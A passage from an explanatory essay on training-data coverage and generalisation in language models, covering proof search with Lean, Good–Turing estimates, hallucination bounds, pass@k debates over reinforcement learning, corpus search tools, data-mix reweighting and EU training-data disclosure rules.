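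This has the same form as the formula for selection bias in a training set, but here the selection is deliberate and favours correct answers.

Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten. The chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is 0.1²⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If a perfect checker tests each step as it is written, the model can retry a failed step before moving on. The attempts then add across steps instead of multiplying, averaging ten per step and 200 in all.

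Real searches are harder than this because Lean checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful, so a system can keep proving true but useless statements forever. A person or system must judge which directions are promising, and in November Alpöge made some of those judgements. Search also fails when the model is extremely unlikely to produce a necessary step. If the chance is 1 in 10²⁰, no realistic number of attempts will produce it. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can make such steps more likely or only favours steps the pretrained model already finds fairly often.

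The proof shows that Claude and Alpöge together could reach every step, but not how improbable those steps were for Claude at the start. Alpöge's guidance probably made the right steps more likely, much as a good choice of inputs helps a network extrapolate.

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. In machine-learning research, for example, an experiment can show whether a new training method works, but the feedback is slow and expensive, so a model can try far fewer ideas than in a proof search. The feedback is also noisy, so a promising result may be luck, whereas a proof step that Lean accepts is valid.

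### Which claims about limits survive

The proofs of 2026 refute the claim that language models can only reproduce what they have read, and any general claim that chains of reasoning fail whenever the combination of steps is new. The artificial-language experiment remains good evidence about models with narrow training. The paper's broader hypothesis can hold only if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as close to the training data, but that definition of "close" would exclude little of mathematics.

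Expert judgement about which problems need new concepts has also turned out to be unreliable. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao expected the Riemann hypothesis to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The solution may well have come from such a connection. A problem can go unsolved for 160 years even if every part of the solution is known, because the right combination is too large or too scattered for anyone to find.

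De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the proof on other grounds. They argue that a proof has to give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. This dispute about the purpose of mathematics does not affect whether the system reached a correct result that its training text lacked.

Zahavy's claim about physics is still open. No theorem can refute it directly, because he tailored it to the physical sciences and expected the jump to take a different form in mathematics. The orbit study's warning also still applies. In mathematics, a checker rejects a wrong argument however plausible it looks, but a wrong physical law that fits all the available data passes every test until someone collects new data.

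Mathematics also differs from prediction in how much more searching can achieve. The Riemann hypothesis follows from axioms that were already in the corpus, so the only difficulty was finding the argument, which more searching could in principle overcome. The default rate of the lender's low-band applicants does not follow from the loans on file, so it can't be found by searching through them.

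## How far can coverage analysis be applied to large training corpora?

The lender could sort its applicants into three score bands and see that it had no loans in one of them. Text has no such natural bands. Language model developers can still measure some kinds of coverage, but they must first decide what to count and what to compare the corpus with.

### Where the definitions strain

The training support is the region of inputs with positive probability. This definition is not much use for text. If the support consists of the strings in the corpus, nearly every long prompt lies outside it, much as nearly every photograph lies outside the convex hull of the training images. Suppose ten words could plausibly come next at every point in a prompt, which gives 10²⁰ plausible strings of 20 words. A corpus of 6 trillion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's, contains fewer than 6 × 10¹² strings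 of that length, so at most about one plausible string in 17 million has occurred in it.

The other reading uses the model's learned distribution. A language model computes token probabilities with softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so every string has some probability and none lies outside the distribution. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that any such model will sometimes produce false statements, and that the important question is how often.

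Selection bias is just as hard to define, because nobody has agreed on what a corpus should represent. It could represent everything people have written, the web as it is today, or the questions users will ask. Correcting the bias with importance weights would also require knowing each document's chance of selection, which is mostly unknown.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

One question has a good answer even when nobody knows the size of the population. If someone draws one more item from the same source, how likely is it to be new? Alan Turing found an estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Take n independent draws and set one aside at random. It is missing from the other n − 1 draws exactly when it occurred only once. The share of draws that occurred once therefore estimates the chance that a further draw is new:

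P(next draw is new) ≈ (number of items seen exactly once) / n

Suppose a corpus mentions people's birthdays 1,000,000 times, and 200,000 of those mentions concern someone whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next mention concerns a new person is then about 20%. The error of this estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of mentions, however the mentions are distributed across people.

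The 20% estimate applies to further birthday mentions from the same source, not to users' questions. The share of questions about people missing from the corpus depends on whom users ask about, and would be close to 100% for their neighbours and close to zero for presidents. The estimate also assumes that mentions are drawn independently. If every page in the corpus had one exact copy, no birthday would appear only once and the estimate would fall to zero, although the copies add no information. Removing duplicates helps, but the estimate then describes distinct documents rather than the web as people encounter it.

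A larger corpus does not necessarily lower the figure. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many power-law distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once no matter how much data one collects.

### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to derive a lower bound on how often a language model makes false statements, or "hallucinates". The bound applies to *calibrated* models. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in the source of its training text. Pretraining with log loss pushes a model towards calibration.

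In the birthday example, a calibrated model has to imitate a source in which 20% of birthday mentions are about new people. The training text doesn't include their birthdays, so the model's dates for them are guesses, and 364 of 365 possible dates are wrong. About 20% of its birthday statements are therefore false, even if the training text contained no errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

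error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

Here n is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. m is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if it varies), which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about s, so no general bound could be much higher.

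The proof assumes the facts are arbitrary, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, where a model can learn the rule. The bound also doesn't cover facts that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala give the example of academic articles, whose titles usually appear on several websites. The bound therefore probably doesn't explain why models invent references, which may have another cause, such as a model being too small to store all the titles.

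The bound applies only to calibrated models, so an uncalibrated model can avoid it. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They attribute its persistence after post-training partly to the tests that developers use. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. They suggest that each question state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

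### Replies to the bound

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under the same main assumptions, a model that makes statements absent from its training data will very probably make false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data cannot remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. They also point out that the framework counts a statement as a fact if the source could have produced it. By this definition, a model trained on text from Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement is correct.

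Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experimental test of this theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is compatible with the theory because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum share of false statements the theory predicts.

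They then further trained small transformers on invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%, with little change in how accurately the model recalled facts when asked. The repetition makes the model overconfident about some familiar facts, so it generates unfamiliar ones less often. The result differed in two GPT-2 models, which have a different design. Late repetition increased their false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. All of these models are also far smaller than any in current use.

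A reply from November 2026 starts from the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this assumption, together with the rarity of true statements, allows almost no discovery by any method. In a real science, some untested candidates are more plausible than others. If a model's plausible candidates have an average probability γ of being true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false statement among them. That is one discovery per false statement if γ is 50%, and one per nine false statements if γ is 10%. A low ratio is acceptable in mathematics because a proof checker rejects the failures.

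In a second stage of training, the team trained two open models to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties, then tested them on formulas added to a public database after the training data's cutoff. The team kept the number of training examples fixed and varied, from 0% to 100%, the share whose combination of elements occurred only once. As this share rose, the models recovered more of the new formulas exactly. A similar experiment on DNA sequences showed the same pattern. In the materials task, the pattern disappeared when the models went through the second-stage data three or five times.

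Training sets with more one-off combinations usually contain a wider variety of combinations too, which could explain the result. To rule this out, the team repeated the materials test with exactly 5,000 combinations in 10,000 examples, and the trend remained. But the repeated test does not isolate the effect of one-off examples. With no one-off examples, every combination has two examples. When one-off examples make up 40% of the set, the other 1,000 combinations have six examples each, and seeing those combinations more often may also help.

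### Coverage of answers

Counting facts works badly for tasks such as proofs or programs, where a model can succeed in many ways and can try more than once. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure designed for repeated attempts. Let p(y | x) be the probability of an answer y to a prompt x in the distribution behind the training data, and q(y | x) the probability that the trained model gives it. Their *coverage profile* is

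Cov_N = P( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N ), with y drawn from p

This is the share of the data's answers whose probability under the model is at least N times too low, so a lower value means better coverage. It matters for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a right answer, a hundred attempts will seldom produce one.

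Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining, is the average log loss. It can favour the wrong model. In a hypothetical example, a test has 100 questions, each with one right answer that the data always give.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 90% on 80 questions, 0.01% on 20 | 10% on all 100 |
| Average log loss | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| Solved in one attempt | 72% | 10% |
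| Solved in 100 attempts | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 20% | 0% |

Model A has the lower loss and does much better on the first attempt. With 100 attempts and a checker, model B does better, as the coverage profile predicts. Chen, Huang and colleagues saw the same kind of mismatch in experiments on finding paths through graphs. Over training, the model's divergence from the data kept falling while its coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success for large N.

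Rare answers are one reason for the difference. Suppose an answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the training set contains 500 examples. The answer has a 61% chance of never appearing, in which case a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. This one answer then makes the expected log loss infinite, while the coverage profile is only 0.1%. Length is another reason. Losses add up over the tokens of an answer, and in the graph task the total divergence grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile at the end of training did not. The paper's main theorem shows that next-token training can achieve good coverage from limited data even when the cross-entropy of whole answers is still poor.

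For real corpora, nobody can compute the coverage profile directly unless the training data come from another model whose probabilities are available, because p(y | x) is otherwise unknown. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore propose indirect ways to choose between versions of a model. The theory also assumes that the training distribution includes good answers to the task with reasonable probability. It explains how well a model preserves the coverage of its corpus, but does not address whether the corpus covers the task.

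### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Best-of-N sampling can only pick from answers that a model already gives. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a checker does more than make those answers more frequent. Most of the evidence uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p per attempt,

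pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 hard school problems and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning stays within the original model's abilities, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can extend them.

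Later work partly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed another small model through training. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% at the first attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before training. That is true for most of the problems, but the rise at 256 attempts is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and training may have added a few new solutions.

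A falling pass@256 may also be misleading. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem cannot raise that figure, but it can make the model rely on fewer kinds of solution, which hurts it on other problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, their model's average on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256. The model could now solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but there were more that it could no longer solve. When the team trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

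The clearest gain comes from an artificial task in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts each, then solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. But 128 failures don't prove that the model had no chance of solving a puzzle. If 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles all fail, the average success rate is probably below 1 in 4,000, but it could still be well above zero.

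Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every string some probability, so reinforcement learning can never add an answer in the strict sense. But raising a proof's probability from 1 in 10²⁰ to 1 in 10 gives the model a new ability for any practical purpose. It is more useful to ask which answers training can make likely. If the model gets eight attempts per problem, even an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in less than 1% of those sets of eight, so training usually has nothing to reward. Training on easier problems has to raise the answer's probability first.

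This fits *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues tested standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so both results can be right. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found reliable gains only when the text mix and model size had given the model enough ability to build on. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests teaching any missing basic skill with further text before reinforcement learning starts. The models in these comparisons are small or from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about how much reinforcement learning added to the leading models of late 2026.

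### Searching a corpus for matching text

When a corpus is public, anyone can check whether it contains a passage. Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for 5 trillion tokens. It stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 steps each for 5 trillion entries. Their positions in the list give the number of occurrences.

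OLMoTrace, released in 2025 and built on infini-gram, takes an answer from an Olmo model and shows within seconds which longer stretches of it appear word for word in the training data. This can reveal a quotation, or a test question that leaked into the corpus. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, since the model might have written the same words without it. An idea with no match may still be in the corpus, in other words or another language. To establish a cause, researchers would have to remove the documents and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions.

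### Reweighting text towards a target

Importance weighting fails on whole documents because hardly any document occurs in both the corpus and the target sample. In 2023 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues avoided this problem with DSIR, which describes a document only by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. DSIR sorts these into 10,000 groups and estimates how often each group occurs in the corpus and in a sample of the desired text. For each word and pair in a document, it divides the group's frequency in the sample by its frequency in the corpus, then multiplies these ratios to get the document's weight. It draws documents in proportion to their weights. Selecting text that resembled Wikipedia and books this way improved results on language-understanding tests by 2 to 2.5% over random selection.

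The weights are useful for ranking documents but would work poorly for unbiased estimation. If each of a document's 1,000 words is only 1% more common in the target, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few documents would dominate any weighted average, for the same reason that small differences in many features eliminate overlap.

The method also matches only the features it measures. The document filter by Kim and colleagues, a relative of DSIR, helped only on the tests whose word frequencies it was matching. The four other tests shared 60% of their word distribution with those tests, so similar vocabulary is evidently not enough for an improvement to carry over.

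DoReMi, also by Xie and colleagues in 2023, changes the proportions of whole sources, such as books or code, without choosing a target population. A small model trains on all the sources, and DoReMi gives more weight to those where this model's loss most exceeds a reference model's. Xie and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting mix. Its average accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the original proportions, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The method is designed to make the model perform reasonably well on every source, but the result depends on how someone divided the corpus into sources.

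In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the proportions of the training mix as an intervention, like the dose of a drug, and asking how a model would have performed with a different mix. Comparing existing models cannot answer this, because they also differ in size, design and post-training. The paper suggests learning a function that predicts performance from the mix, so that developers need not retrain a large model for every candidate mix.

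RegMix, by Qian Liu and colleagues, trained 512 tiny models on different data mixes, fitted a regression to the results, and used it to choose a mix for a model a thousand times larger. That model outperformed 64 others of the same size trained on other mixes. Because the researchers assigned the mixes themselves, the effects measured in the small models are causal. Applying them to the large model is an extrapolation, and it becomes harder to check as models grow, since nobody trains 64 versions of a leading model.

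### Which obstacles could go away

Most of these methods need the training text, which the leading companies keep secret. They could release it, as the developer of the Olmo models has. The European Union's AI Act requires limited disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of their training content, and those with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template asks them to name the large public data sets they used, their crawlers and the period of crawling. They must also list the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) and state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text from other AI models.

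Such a summary can show that a certain newspaper was among the main sources, but it need not include the documents, their counts or the proportions of the mix, so it cannot support the calculations in this section. It gives the corpus's size only as a broad range. One range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it covers both GPT-NL's public corpus and Olmo 3's, which is about eleven times larger.

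Synthetic text is harder to deal with. If a model rewrites one rare fact in ten ways, the fact no longer counts as seen once, yet the corpus still has only one independent source for it. Synthetic text can also bring in knowledge from outside the corpus. In the materials experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, wrote the reasoning for the second stage of training. Its own training data may have described materials that the researchers treated as undiscovered in the test. The first stage used no such text and showed the same trend, so the main result probably stands. Developers can label the text they generate, but not all the machine-written pages they collect from the web.

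Even if a corpus is fully disclosed, the results of a coverage analysis will still depend on how its entries are represented. Suppose a data set contains water (H₂O) and hydrogen peroxide (H₂O₂) once each. If entries are counted by formula, each formula occurs once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next entry will be new is 100%. If they are counted by combination of elements, as Uzunoglu and colleagues do, the combination of hydrogen and oxygen occurs twice, and the estimate is 0%. Two entries are far too few for a real estimate, but a larger data set would not make the two figures agree, because one concerns new formulas and the other concerns new combinations of elements.
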